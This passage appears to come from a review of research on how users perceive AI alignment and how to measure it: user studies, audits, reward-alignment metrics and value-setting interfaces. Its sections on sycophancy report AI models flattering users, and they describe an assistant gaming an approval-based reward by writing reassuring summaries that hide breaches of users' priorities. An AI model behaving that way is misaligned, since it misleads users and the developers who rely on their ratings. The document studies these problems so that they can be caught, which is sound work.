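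### Ideas that take on the assistant's values

The students could compare each recommendation with the drone's report, but people who write with an assistant may find it harder to notice its influence. Guo, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of AI Value Alignment in Collaborative Ideation*, asked 180 people to suggest solutions to practical problems, once alone and once with a GPT-4 assistant. Each person first gave their position, from 0 to 10, on one of three subjects: economic policy, automation or workplace hierarchy. The researchers then randomly assigned each person an assistant that supported one end of the scale, the other end or neither.

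GPT-4 also scored each finished idea from 0 to 10 for the position it reflected. On a sample of the economics answers, its scores correlated at .84 with human raters' scores. Ideas averaged 5.9 when people worked alone, 7.5 with an assistant that supported the top end of the scale, and 3.7 with one that supported the bottom end.

People's ratings of their own ideas hardly reflected this. They rated their ideas 3.60 on a five-point scale when the assistant shared their position and 3.81 when it opposed it, and the difference wasn't significant. How influenced people felt was also unrelated to how far their ideas had moved. They did find the task harder with an opposing assistant than with a neutral one. They also felt less ownership of their ideas when working with any assistant, even one that agreed with them, than when working alone.

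Guo and colleagues also report no difference in how people perceived the assistant, but this result needs checking because the paper gives identical averages for perception of the assistant and for idea quality. These include an average perception rating for people who worked alone and had no assistant to rate.

The sessions lasted about five minutes and nobody had a stake in the problems, so participants may have accepted suggestions to save time. The study therefore doesn't show that the assistant changed anyone's values. But an assistant that helps write email may cause harm just by changing the text, since the user sends it to other people.

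### Matching a person without serving them

People may also like an agent because it resembles them, which is different from how well it acts on their priorities. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) had 150 people plan a day in New York with a chatbot that showed low, medium or high levels of five personality traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness. Rahman and Desai scored each match from 0 to 1 by how close the person's traits were to the chatbot's. People with a closer match trusted the chatbot more (a correlation of .29) and liked it more (.30).

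Most of this may come from the chatbot's personality rather than the match. Few people have extreme scores on all five traits, so the medium chatbot matched people best, and it also got the highest average ratings. After Rahman and Desai controlled for which chatbot each person had used, the match explained only another 2.5% of the variation in trust and no significant amount in the five other ratings. Competence may also have affected the ratings. The low chatbot lacked conscientiousness and emotional stability, which a travel agent needs, and people rated it as less intelligent than the medium one.

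Even a clear effect of personality would not be an effect of alignment, because a reserved traveller might enjoy talking to a reserved chatbot that ignores their budget. Matching the agent's values to the user's can also fail to produce alignment, since someone who wants power over others probably doesn't want an assistant with the same ambition.

In *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction*, Li and Xu (2025) varied values directly. In their second experiment, 116 young adults filled in a questionnaire on Schwartz's values and then saw charts comparing their answers with the values of two advisers. The advisers were AI systems for half the participants and people for the other half. Participants strongly preferred the adviser whose values were similar to their own. For AI advisers, the effect on whose advice they would adopt was d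 = 1.63. When the question was about values, similarity mattered less for AI advisers than for human ones.

The advisers in this experiment never gave any advice, so participants could not confuse skill with values. But the charts made the match obvious, and Li and Xu excluded anyone who misidentified it, so participants may have guessed which adviser they were supposed to prefer. Real users have no such charts and have to work out an agent's priorities from what it does.

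### Advisers that might act for the user

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, kept advisers about equally competent while varying both their decisions and their reasons. They used eight everyday dilemmas in which two of Schwartz's values conflict, such as going to a close friend's birthday party or staying home to prepare for a presentation at work. A language model wrote four replies to each dilemma, combining each decision with each value as the reason for it. All the replies argued confidently for a reasonable option, so none contained an obvious mistake. Annotators then checked that readers could tell which decision and which value each reply expressed.

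The 121 participants filled in a 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Park and colleagues used the scores to give each person three advisers. One matched both the decision the person's values favoured and their reasons, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. Participants most often chose to ask the adviser that matched only their reasons (40% of choices, about 8 percentage points more than the fully matched adviser). For a parent who puts family first, this adviser might recommend taking a promotion because the money would support the children, even though the parent's values favoured turning it down.

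These results do not establish that people care more about an adviser's reasons than its decisions. The decision that a person's values favoured was inferred from their questionnaire scores, and Park and colleagues say that they did not use the scores to predict what people would actually choose. Some participants may have picked the adviser with the "wrong" decision because they agreed with that decision. Asking participants for their own decision before showing any advice would test this. Others may have wanted to hear a good argument for the option they did not favour.

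Participants then considered new tasks in which they could consult an adviser, let it draft a message or let it act for them. Their preference between the two advisers that shared their reasons shifted 12.9 percentage points towards the fully matched one, though no adviser was a consistent favourite. People refused all three advisers in 12% of choices about consulting and 38% of choices about acting. Researchers who want to know which agent people would allow to act should therefore not ask only which one they would consult. These tasks were also hypothetical, and people may decide differently when an agent is about to send a real message.

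### Experiments with agents that carry out tasks

Some studies give people a working agent but vary something other than its values. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) describes a study in which 248 people used a language-model agent for tasks such as booking flights and making payments. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out both affected trust, but plan quality reflects the agent's competence rather than its values.

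In *DoubleAgents* (2025), 10 people spent two days scheduling seminar speakers in a simulated environment, with an agent that gradually adapted to their values and preferences. They rated alignment, trust and their comfort with automation before the first of two sessions and after each one. The study didn't compare this agent with one whose priorities were fixed, so people's ratings could also have changed because they got used to the system.

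People may also trust an agent more because they helped shape it. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 participants to build agents that represented their preferences about household energy. Most participants came to feel well represented, although alignment was mixed in a separate check. A researcher could separate the effect of participation from that of alignment by having everyone help shape an agent, then giving half of them one that ignores their input, and explaining this afterwards.

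Competence and alignment can also conflict. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) had people choose between an agent that did correct work but ignored how deeply they wanted it to intervene, and one that respected their wishes but produced work that needed revision. This choice shows how much competence people would give up for alignment, which a comparison of equally skilled agents can't show.

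*Foundations of Proactive Agents* also found that trust fell after repeated misalignment and did not necessarily recover when the agent behaved well again. In the study by Bhat and colleagues, for example, each student used all three robots, so someone who started with a badly matched robot may have distrusted the next one too. Balancing the order spreads this effect across the robots but doesn't remove it. Comparing only the first missions would avoid the problem but require many more students.

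Researchers can find realistic differences in values by looking at what users complain about. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts about using OpenClaw, an open-source agent. According to the paper, the values at stake mainly concern what an agent may spend, what it may access and when it must ask, rather than the result it returns. A researcher can vary these without changing the agent's skill. For example, two agents could book the same flight, but only one would ask permission before using the user's card.

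### Faults to check before recruiting anyone

| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
| The versions differ in competence as well as values | Compare them on cases where no values conflict, and have participants rate skill separately |
| The agent resembles participants but doesn't serve them | Keep its tone and personality constant, and vary only which priorities it acts on |
| The task is too safe for misalignment to matter | Count how often the versions act differently, and give participants something to lose |
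| The sample is small and consists of students | Recruit people who would use the agent or be affected by it, and plan for the smallest difference that matters |

The last check can require many participants even when each one uses every version. Park and colleagues calculated from a pilot that they needed roughly 75 to 100 people to detect a within-person difference of about .3 standard deviations, three to four times as many as the 24 students who used the robot advisers.

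A test of the email assistant could use 40 requests from students. Perhaps 25 would be routine requests that any sensible teacher would answer the same way, and in the other 15, consistency would conflict with care. One version of the assistant would prioritize consistency and the other would prioritize care, but both would use the same facts and tone. If the versions handle the routine requests equally well, differences in their ratings are more likely to come from their priorities.

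The participants should be teachers who answer the 15 difficult requests themselves before they see the assistant. Their answers would show which version suits each teacher, and the researcher could then assign the versions at random. Afterwards, the researcher would compare PVAS scores, ratings of the assistant's skill, the number of replies that teachers opened or changed, and how often the sent replies agreed with the teacher's earlier answers. A separate group of students could rate the replies, since the teachers can't say how a refusal feels to the person who receives it.

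## Checking the feeling of alignment against what the agent does

Teachers in such an experiment might give one version of the assistant high PVAS scores even though its replies often contradict the answers they wrote. Bhat and colleagues found a milder mismatch, in which students trusted the adapting robot more but did not perform measurably better. Whether the teachers would be mistaken depends on what alignment is, which researchers disagree about.

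### What the user's judgement is evidence of

Hegemann and colleagues describe alignment as both a property of the model and "an essential emergent consequence of interaction" between a person and an agent. Whether someone experiences an agent as aligned depends partly on how it finds out what matters to them, how it explains its actions and when it asks before acting. One could go further than they do and claim that the user's judgement is part of what makes the agent aligned.

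The best argument for this stronger claim is that people often have no settled priorities until they have to decide a particular case. Before reading the refusal, the email user may never have weighed consistency against a family emergency. If so, the user had no existing priority for the assistant to match, and their reaction helped settle what their values required. People may also care about being consulted, so an assistant that always guesses right without asking could still fail a user who wants to make such decisions personally.

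On the other view, alignment is a property of the agent, so users can be wrong about it. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) defines a robot as exactly aligned with a person if its behaviour is the best possible under that person's reward function. Other researchers judge alignment by the agent's objectives. McKinlay and colleagues trace this approach to an influential paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot tries to maximize a reward that only the human knows. On this view, a user's rating is useful evidence of alignment but can miss some problems, just as a patient with high blood pressure can feel well.

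The two views lead to different studies. A researcher who holds the first would collect people's judgements repeatedly, including after they have lived with the results, and would treat a change of mind as new information about their values. A researcher who holds the second would record people's priorities before they use the agent, score its behaviour against that record, and use their alignment ratings to find out how well they detect misalignment.

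Both views seem right about part of the judgement. When the email user calls the assistant aligned, they are relying on a standard, that a severe emergency outweighs the rule, and on a belief, that the assistant grants requests in such emergencies. The user has authority over the standard but can be wrong about what the assistant sent. So the user's judgement could be part of what makes the agent aligned only if the user knows what the agent did.

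Even an informed judgement has limits. An agent's explanations can change the standard the user judges it by, as the VAPT interviews suggested when a student gave up his own answer because of a fluent argument. The user's satisfaction with the refusal also does not help the student who needed an extension.

A study can respect both views by collecting the rating twice, once in the usual way and once after the user has read a sample of what the agent did, without the agent's commentary. If the rating falls, the first one was probably higher because the user lacked information. If it stays high even though the agent's behaviour contradicts the user's written priorities, the researcher needs to ask whether the user has changed their mind or wrote a list that didn't describe their priorities well.

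### An audit with invented numbers

In this invented example, users of an email assistant write down their priorities. Without seeing the users' ratings, auditors compare 100 completed tasks with those priorities and find that 20 tasks breach them. The users rate 84 of the 100 tasks as aligned and notice only 8 of the 20 breaches.

| | Within the priorities | Breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User calls the task aligned | 72 | 12 | 84 |
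| User calls the task misaligned | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Users missed 60% of the assistant's breaches, and half of their complaints were about tasks that complied. Perceived alignment (84%) and tested alignment (80%) are close only because these two kinds of error nearly cancel out, so someone who compared only the totals might wrongly conclude that users judge the assistant well.

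Users and auditors agreed on 80 tasks, which is no better than calling every task aligned. The chance-corrected agreement (kappa) is about .32. The ratings are still somewhat informative, since a task that a user approves has an 86% chance of being within the priorities (72 of 84), compared with 80% for a random task. Complaints are more informative, since a task that a user complains about has a 50% chance of being a breach, compared with 20% for a random task. A team with little time should therefore read the complaints first, but it also has to sample the approved tasks, which contain most of the breaches.

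Some of the eight complaints about compliant tasks may come from users who discovered a value missing from their list. In those cases the list is at fault, even though the complaints count as false alarms on the view that alignment is a fact about behaviour. The auditors can show the users who complained the task alongside the relevant priority, and ask whether they want to withdraw the complaint or amend the list. The auditors should count amendments separately, because otherwise they could turn any disagreement into agreement by rewriting the standard afterwards.

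An audit of 100 tasks is also too small to estimate precisely how many breaches users notice. If they notice 8 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 60%. The auditors could get a better estimate by including more tasks in which values conflict, as long as they weight the results to match the normal mix of tasks before reporting an overall rate. They should also record how serious each breach is, because the twelve missed breaches might be slightly stiff greetings or refusals to bereaved students.

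### Comparing priorities and comparing choices

People can check emails against a list of priorities, but a robot or a car makes too many small decisions to check this way. Researchers have developed more formal checks, most of which represent a person's values as a reward function. Such a function might be a weighted sum of an outcome's features, such as speed, safety and battery use for a delivery robot.

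Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed four measures of how well a person understands a robot's reward function. Two of them concern features. The person either describes in their own words what the robot takes into account, or picks features from a list that includes some the robot ignores. In both cases, the person also says which features matter more. The score is the overlap between the person's account and the true one:

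overlap = items in both accounts / items in either account

The items are the features and the pairwise rankings between them.

The other two measures concern behaviour. In one, the person sees several possible behaviours and picks the one that the robot's reward function ranks highest, and the score is the share of correct picks. In the other, the person demonstrates what they think is the best behaviour, and the score depends on how much reward the demonstration falls short of the best possible:

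score = 1 − (best reward − demonstrated reward) / best reward

A demonstration worth 8 when the best is worth 10 scores .8. The formula works only if the best possible reward is positive. If every reward is negative and the best possible is −10, a demonstration worth −20 scores 2, and a worse one scores even higher. Researchers who use only penalties have to rescale them first.

These four measures show whether someone understands the robot, not whether it shares their priorities. Emma could describe accurately how her care robot puts her health above her wishes and still object to it. To measure alignment, the researcher has to ask people what they would take into account and what they would choose, then compare their answers with what the robot takes into account and chooses. Both sets of questions are worth asking, because someone who understands an agent poorly may assume it shares their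 priorities and so rate it highly.

*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) tested four metrics for the alignment of reward functions in an experiment with people. Factor analysis pointed to two components. Feature alignment is how similar a person's features and weights are to the agent's. Policy alignment is the similarity between their policies, or rules for choosing an action in each situation. *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023) is the journal paper on this validation.

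It makes sense that these would be separate, because an agent can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose the email user ranks the severity of an emergency first, then consistency, then the time left before the deadline. The assistant considers the same three things but puts consistency first. The two accounts share three features and two rankings (severity and consistency are both above the deadline). They order severity and consistency differently, which adds two unshared items, so the overlap is 5/7, or .71, even though the assistant will refuse the bereaved student. The reverse also happens, since two agents with quite different weights will give the same answer to any request where those weights don't conflict.

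For most agents that run on language models, nobody has a list of features and weights to compare with the user's. Asking the model about its values is a poor substitute, because ValueActionLens, a study cited by Hegemann and colleagues, found discrepancies between the values that models state and the actions they select. Policy alignment is therefore the more practical component to test, and comparing a teacher's own replies with the assistant's is a simple way to test it.

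Showing people all of the weights may not be a good idea, even when they are available. In Sanneman's experiments, complete and direct explanations of a reward function gave people more information but also more work. Explanations that grouped features into broader concepts looked promising, if the concepts suited the task and the user.

### A driver's test for agents

Comparing choices raises the question of which situations to use. Brown and colleagues wanted the equivalent of a driver's test, a short set of questions that a person could give to any agent to find out whether it is aligned. They start from a definition that allows a margin of error, ε:

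V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε, for every situation s

V\*(s) is the value, by the person's standards, of acting as well as possible from situation s onwards. V(s) is the value of acting as the agent does. The agent is aligned within ε if V(s) is at most ε below V\*(s) in every situation, and exactly aligned if ε is 0. This standard is demanding because a single refusal that loses more than ε is enough to fail it, even alongside ninety-nine routine replies that meet it.

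Checking every situation is usually impossible, so Brown and colleagues assume the robot is rational, meaning that it always acts to maximize a reward function of its own. They also assume this function is a weighted sum of features that the robot and the person share. The robot's answer to each question then rules out some of the weights it might have.

In one of their examples, a robot crosses an island to reach a goal. The person's reward function gives 50 points for the goal, −1 for each square of land and −50 for each square of water. Suppose one route crosses five squares of land, and another crosses three squares of land and one of water. A robot that gives land a weight of −1 and water a weight of −50 loses 5 points on the first route and 53 on the second, so it takes the dry route. A robot that gives both a weight of −1 loses 5 points on the first route and 4 on the second, so it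 takes the shortcut and fails.

Two such questions are enough to verify any rational robot on this island. One checks that the robot prefers reaching the goal to wandering further over land, and the other that it prefers crossing land to crossing water. Any weights that pass lead to routes that are also best by the person's standards, so the test works without revealing the robot's exact weights.

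The result is much weaker for an agent that the tester can only watch. If the agent acts with some randomness, it can choose correctly once and wrongly the next time in the same situation, so no finite set of observed actions can establish exact alignment. Brown and colleagues tried several ways of choosing informative situations. Picking situations where a bad choice would have serious consequences produced many redundant questions, since different situations are often dangerous for the same reason. A method borrowed from machine teaching, which looks for a small set of examples that would teach the reward function to a learner, had the highest accuracy of the methods that relied on actions.

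People generally can't write down their reward function either, so Brown and colleagues inferred one from choices between pairs of behaviours in a driving simulation, then built the test from those choices. With a simulated person, the best tests classified agents with 100% accuracy, and one of them needed only six of the 100 choices collected as questions. With real people's choices, a pilot test reached 72%. Flipping a coin would get about half right, so this is some evidence that the approach can work with people, but 72% is too low to certify a care robot. Real people choose inconsistently and notice things that the listed features leave out.

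Brown and colleagues also prove that two test environments can be enough to verify a rational agent across an infinite family of environments, if they all share the same states and reward function. The tester must be able to construct any environment and inspect everything the agent would do in it. The result depends heavily on the agent being rational, because the tester has to infer its behaviour in new situations from its behaviour in old ones. But an email assistant may be cautious with one phrasing of a request and careless with another, in which case no reward function describes it well. McKinlay and colleagues say one reason to work on alignment is that people can't anticipate every scenario an agent may face, and a short test does not remove that problem when the agent is inconsistent.

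### Ranking behaviours

A driver's test gives only a pass or a fail, but a developer choosing between two imperfect reward functions needs to know which is closer to what the person wants. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this. (RL is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by maximizing a reward.) A person ranks several behaviours, the developer calculates how the reward function ranks them, and the coefficient measures how closely the two rankings agree.

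Their example has four ways for a self-driving car to behave:

| Behaviour | Reward | Rank by reward | Rank by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely to the destination | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Drives safely 90% of the time, crashes 10% | .9 × 10 − .1 × 50 = 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four behaviours make six pairs. The rankings agree on five of them and disagree on one, because the person would rather stay parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash. Without ties, the coefficient is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

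(5 − 1) / 6 = .67

A coefficient of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If the reward function had only tied the parked car with the risky one, the coefficient would be .91, because with the correction for ties, a tie lowers the coefficient less than a reversal does.

The coefficient doesn't change if the developer multiplies all the rewards by the same positive number. It also doesn't change under some common adjustments that help an agent learn faster, provided the behaviours in each comparison start from the same conditions. This is useful because two reward functions can look very different and still rank behaviours in the same order.

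However, the coefficient weights every pair equally, so swapping any two neighbours in the ranking gives .67, whether the mistake concerns a serious risk of a crash or two nearly identical routes. A developer therefore needs to see which pairs are reversed as well as the coefficient. Here, the risky car and the parked car are reversed because the penalty for a crash is too small. Changing it from −50 to −100 gives the risky car an expected reward of .9 × 10 − .1 × 100 = −1, which puts it below the parked car and raises the coefficient to 1.

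Even a perfect score covers only the behaviours that the person ranked. With the new penalty, a car that crashes 5% of the time has an expected reward of .95 × 10 − .05 × 100 = 4.5, so it still scores higher than staying parked. The person would presumably disagree, but was never asked to rank such a car. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including behaviours that differ in kind, and it also seems wise to include several levels of any serious risk. In their test environment, a grid of sixteen squares, 12 behaviours gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200, but more complex environments may need more.

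Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps developers by asking 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose reward functions for an agent in this grid. The agent must find food and water, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 behaviours, with video clips, and then repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They did this with the functions alone, with the coefficients added, and with the coefficients and a plot of the rankings.

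With the functions alone, they picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the coefficient, they did so 93% of the time, and adding the plot made little difference (95%). The coefficient also reduced their reported workload from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. They took about half as long with it, but the difference was not statistically significant and excludes the time an expert needs to produce a ranking.

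Muslimani and colleagues simulated the expert in this study by ranking behaviours according to the time the agent spent without hunger. They used the same measure to decide which reward function was better, so the ranking was correct by design, and the study shows that the coefficient helps people use a correct ranking. A real expert might rank the behaviours inconsistently or overlook something in a video, and the coefficient would then steer the developer towards the expert's mistakes.

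The checks also need different things from the agent:

| Check | What it needs from the person | What it needs from the agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Written priorities | A record of completed tasks | Rare failures outside the sample |
| Feature alignment | What matters, in order | Its features and weights | A swap of the two top priorities |
| Policy alignment | Their own choices | Its choices in the same situations | Situations nobody chose to include |
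| Driver's test | A reward function, or choices between behaviours | Its weights, preferences or actions | Inconsistent behaviour |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | A ranking of behaviours | Its reward function | An agent that learned something other than its reward |

An audit and a comparison of choices are the realistic options for the email assistant. A developer who trains one could also compute the coefficient by having the user rank a dozen replies and comparing that ranking with the reward model's.

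### When users prefer flattery

In the invented audit, users missed breaches. Users may also approve of an agent because it tells them what they want to hear, a behavior AI researchers call sycophancy.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, days after releasing it, because the model had become excessively flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update partly because the automated evaluations looked good and the users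 who tried the model in a small comparison seemed to like it.

Experiments have found the same preference. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,604 people got either flattering or non-flattering AI responses about conflicts between people. In one experiment, participants talked with the AI about a real conflict from their own lives. Those who got flattering responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

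Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found something similar for political topics in three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them, and talking with an agreeable chatbot made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. They also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the ones that challenged them as highly biased. These results give reason to doubt that users will notice flattery and rate an agent lower for it.

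Neither study shows directly that people approve of agents that breach their values. The researchers chose willingness to repair a relationship as their standard, and some participants may have had good reasons not to apologize. Someone who wants moral support from a chatbot might endorse the flattering version even after hearing exactly what it does. In a stronger test, people would first say what they want from advice, such as hearing the other side, and researchers would then check whether they still prefer the flattering version when it ignores that request. But the experiments are good evidence that people can approve of an agent more for reasons unrelated to how well it serves them.

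### Training on perceived alignment

Hegemann and colleagues suggest training on PVAS scores because current methods never collect users' judgments of whether the system understood what they cared about. They describe two ways to do this but leave testing them to future work.

In one, a grading model reads the transcript and fills in the questionnaire on the user's behalf, and the score becomes the reward. This costs little to run, but nobody knows whether the grader's answers match the user's. Researchers could find out by having users answer the same items about the same interactions. Hegemann and colleagues note elsewhere that the length and order of responses can sway models used as judges. On the other hand, a grader that reads everything would see the refusal in the sent folder, which the user might miss.

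In the other approach, users fill in the six-item short form after an interaction, and developers train a reward model to predict their answers. These answers take more effort to collect, but they come from the people whose values are at stake. However, they miss anything those people don't notice.

In both cases, the system may learn only to appear understanding, as Hegemann and colleagues warn. The invented audit shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer tries two new versions of the assistant. One still commits 20 breaches, but writes such reassuring summaries that users notice only 2. The other commits 10 breaches, and users notice 4, the same share as before. In every version, users also object to a tenth of the compliant tasks.

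| Version | Breaches | Noticed | Complaints about compliant tasks | Tasks called aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 20 | 8 | 8 | 84 |
| Reassuring summaries | 20 | 2 | 8 | 90 |
| Half the breaches | 10 | 4 | 9 | 87 |

Training on approval alone would favour the reassuring version, although the other version serves users much better. The reassuring version is probably also easier to learn, since changing the tone of a summary is simpler than learning how each user weighs care against consistency.

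The questionnaire has the same weakness. An agent could raise its score on "can put itself in my shoes" or "understands how its actions affect me" with a few sympathetic sentences. Scores on the manifestation items are harder to raise through tone alone because those items concern outcomes and actions, but users can judge only the outcomes they have seen.

Hegemann and colleagues' remedy is to pair the PVAS score with behavioural tests, but how a developer combines the two matters. If the reward is simply their sum, a large gain in charm can outweigh a small increase in breaches. It seems safer to require a version to pass the behavioural test first and use the PVAS score only to choose among those that pass. The developer should also keep some test cases out of training, since a system can learn to do well on familiar cases just as it can learn to sound sympathetic.

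They also advise re-examining the scale's validity once developers have trained systems to score well on it. Researchers could repeat the comparison of the careful and risky cars using agents trained on the PVAS, including some known to breach users' priorities. If those agents score the same as the ones that comply, the scale no longer distinguishes them and developers should stop using it as a reward. An earlier warning sign would be PVAS scores that keep rising between versions while the audited breach rate stays the same.

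## Interfaces for stating values directly

An audit can show that an assistant goes against its users' priorities only if the users have stated those priorities. Users can state them by filling in a questionnaire, ranking values, moving sliders or writing instructions.

| Interface | What the person does | What the machine receives | How its behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Answers questions about themselves | A score for each value | It favours the high-scoring values that bear on a request |
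| Ranked list | Puts values in order | An order, without distances | The higher value wins, or a designer turns ranks into weights |
| Sliders | Sets a weight for each value | A list of numbers | It adds up the weights to score each option |
| Written instructions | Writes sentences | Text | A language model interprets the text with each request |

### Questionnaires and ranked lists

A questionnaire leaves the machine to work out what a person's general priorities mean for a particular request. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested ways of doing this with 152 varied profiles from Americans who had filled in the PVQ-RR. A language model answered requests for advice in which values conflict. For each request, a second model labelled each of the 19 values as relevant (1), partly relevant (.5) or irrelevant (0), and a program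 calculated

priority = the person's centred score × relevance

The prompt then listed the two highest-priority values. It also listed up to two relevant values that the person considers less important than average, with an instruction to play them down.

A third model rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh correlated these ratings with the person's scores. The correlation was .13 when the model writing the answers knew nothing about the person, .29 when it had the full profile and .37 when it had only the selected values. Adding extra training for each value to the selection raised it to .52. The test slightly favours the selected values, because the same relevance labels decided which values the prompt named and which counted in the score. Human readers saw a smaller difference. When 51 people rated how strongly the answers expressed the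 selected values, personalized answers averaged 4.62 out of 6 and answers without personalization averaged 4.44.

The method worked least well for people who put power, wealth or status first, perhaps because these values conflict with the model's cautious and sociable defaults.

It would also not work for the email user, whose profile puts caring above rules, because the prompt would instruct the assistant to favour caring whenever someone asks for an extension.

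A ranked list is quicker to fill in and makes people choose between values, since only one can come first. But it doesn't record how much more the first value matters than the second. If the assistant applies the order strictly, the second value counts only when the options tie on the first. An assistant that put care strictly above consistency would grant an extension for a mild cold because granting it is slightly kinder. The designer can avoid this by converting ranks into weights, but then the designer decides how much more the first value matters.

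### A social media feed with 19 sliders

Sliders let people set those weights themselves. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments from 2025 that re-ranked people's own Twitter feeds by Schwartz's 19 values.

GPT-4o read each post, with its images and links, and scored it on every value from 0 (the value is absent or contradicted) to 6 (strongly expressed). On 4,562 posts that people had also labelled, the model's scores differed from the human consensus by .95 points on average, compared with 1.07 for a single annotator. A post that mocks tradition gets the same 0 for tradition as a post about the weather, so turning tradition up does not rank the mocking post below the weather post.

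Each slider runs from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more) in steps of .25. The ranking rule is

post's score = sum over all values of (slider × the post's score on that value)

The feed shows the highest-scoring posts first and keeps Twitter's order for ties. Suppose a user moves three sliders, and the feed contains two posts. In post A, a colleague thanks her team after a promotion. In post B, a church organizes meals for a sick neighbour.

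| Value | Slider | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Achievement | .5 | 6 | 0 |
| Tradition | −.25 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | 2 + 3 + 0 = 5 | 5 + 0 − 1 = 4 |

Post A comes first, although the user set caring highest and post B expresses much more of it.

In the first experiment, 141 Americans filled in the PVQ-RR, and the program ranked their feeds by each of their top four values separately. For each value, participants saw two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts, one ranked by that value and one in Twitter's order, and picked the one that contained more of the value. They were right in 76.1% of trials, and 36.8% of participants were right all four times, compared with about 6% expected from guessing. Participants recognized feeds ranked by caring 89.7% of the time, but those ranked by interpersonal conformity, meaning not upsetting other people, only 47.1% of the time.

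In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Depending on their group, they could move up to one, two, three, four, five or all 19. They then tried to pick out the feed built on their own settings, and succeeded in 63.4% of trials. People who had moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved more.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that people can recognize their own feeds, and the results are above the 50% expected from guessing. But if people guessed whenever they didn't recognize their feed, a success rate of 63.4% means they recognized it in only about 27% of trials (2 × .634 − 1). The same correction gives 52% for the first experiment.

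Some participants may also have succeeded by recognizing Twitter's feed, which was heavy on pleasure and novelty. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a randomly shuffled feed instead of Twitter's and got similar results, which makes this less likely. But ranking by values brings up posts with strong values in general, so a participant could still choose the more earnest feed without recognizing their own settings in it. A harder test would pair each participant's feed with one built from someone else's slider settings.

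Recognizing a feed is also different from feeling that it is aligned. The experiments did not show whether people would rather read the feed they had made, and a PVAS rating after a week of use would be better evidence.

Among the 47 people who could move every slider, the settings correlated with their PVQ-RR scores at only .39 on average. Some of this mismatch is measurement error, but people may also want a feed to show them something other than what they consider important in life. Someone who cares a lot about personal security may not want to read about burglaries. So a designer who fills in the sliders from a questionnaire should let the user change them.

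### When two sliders conflict

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues admit that their interface hid some conflicts between values because users could adjust each slider independently. In the example, with the achievement slider at 0, post A scores 2 and post B comes first. Raising achievement to .5 puts post A first. The caring slider is still at its maximum, so the screen doesn't show that caring now has less influence.

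Turning up every slider by the same factor doesn't change the order of the posts, because the order depends only on the ratios between the sliders. For example, three sliders at 1 produce the same feed as three sliders at .25.

This is a good argument for a fixed budget of points, in which raising one value takes points from the others. A budget rules out almost no rankings. In the example, the sliders add up to 1.75, counting the negative one by its absolute value. Dividing them all by 1.75 fits them to a budget of 1 and gives the posts scores of 2.86 and 2.29, in the same order as before. The user loses only some fine adjustments, because of rounding, and can see that the extra points for achievement came from caring.

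The closest the feed study came to testing a budget was limiting how many sliders people could move. This limit rules out rankings, because every other value stays at 0. People with a low limit complained that it was hard to choose, and some with all 19 sliders felt overwhelmed, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much effort they reported. People who find it hard to choose have at least noticed that their values compete, so the complaints aren't necessarily a reason to drop limits.

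Designers can also force a trade-off by showing the user a conflict and asking which side should take priority. If the user wants post B first and leaves the other two sliders alone, achievement has to stay below .33, because post A's score is 2 + 6 × achievement and post B's is 4. The program can then lower the slider or explain that the two requests are incompatible. Poole and Jahanbakhsh wrote 1,501 scenarios covering 132 pairs of conflicting values, which could be used as questions. Users are unlikely to answer 132 questions, so an interface should ask only about values that the user has set high and that often conflict in their feed.

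Telling the model which values to play down also helps. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed that instruction, the model's answers fitted people's profiles less well.

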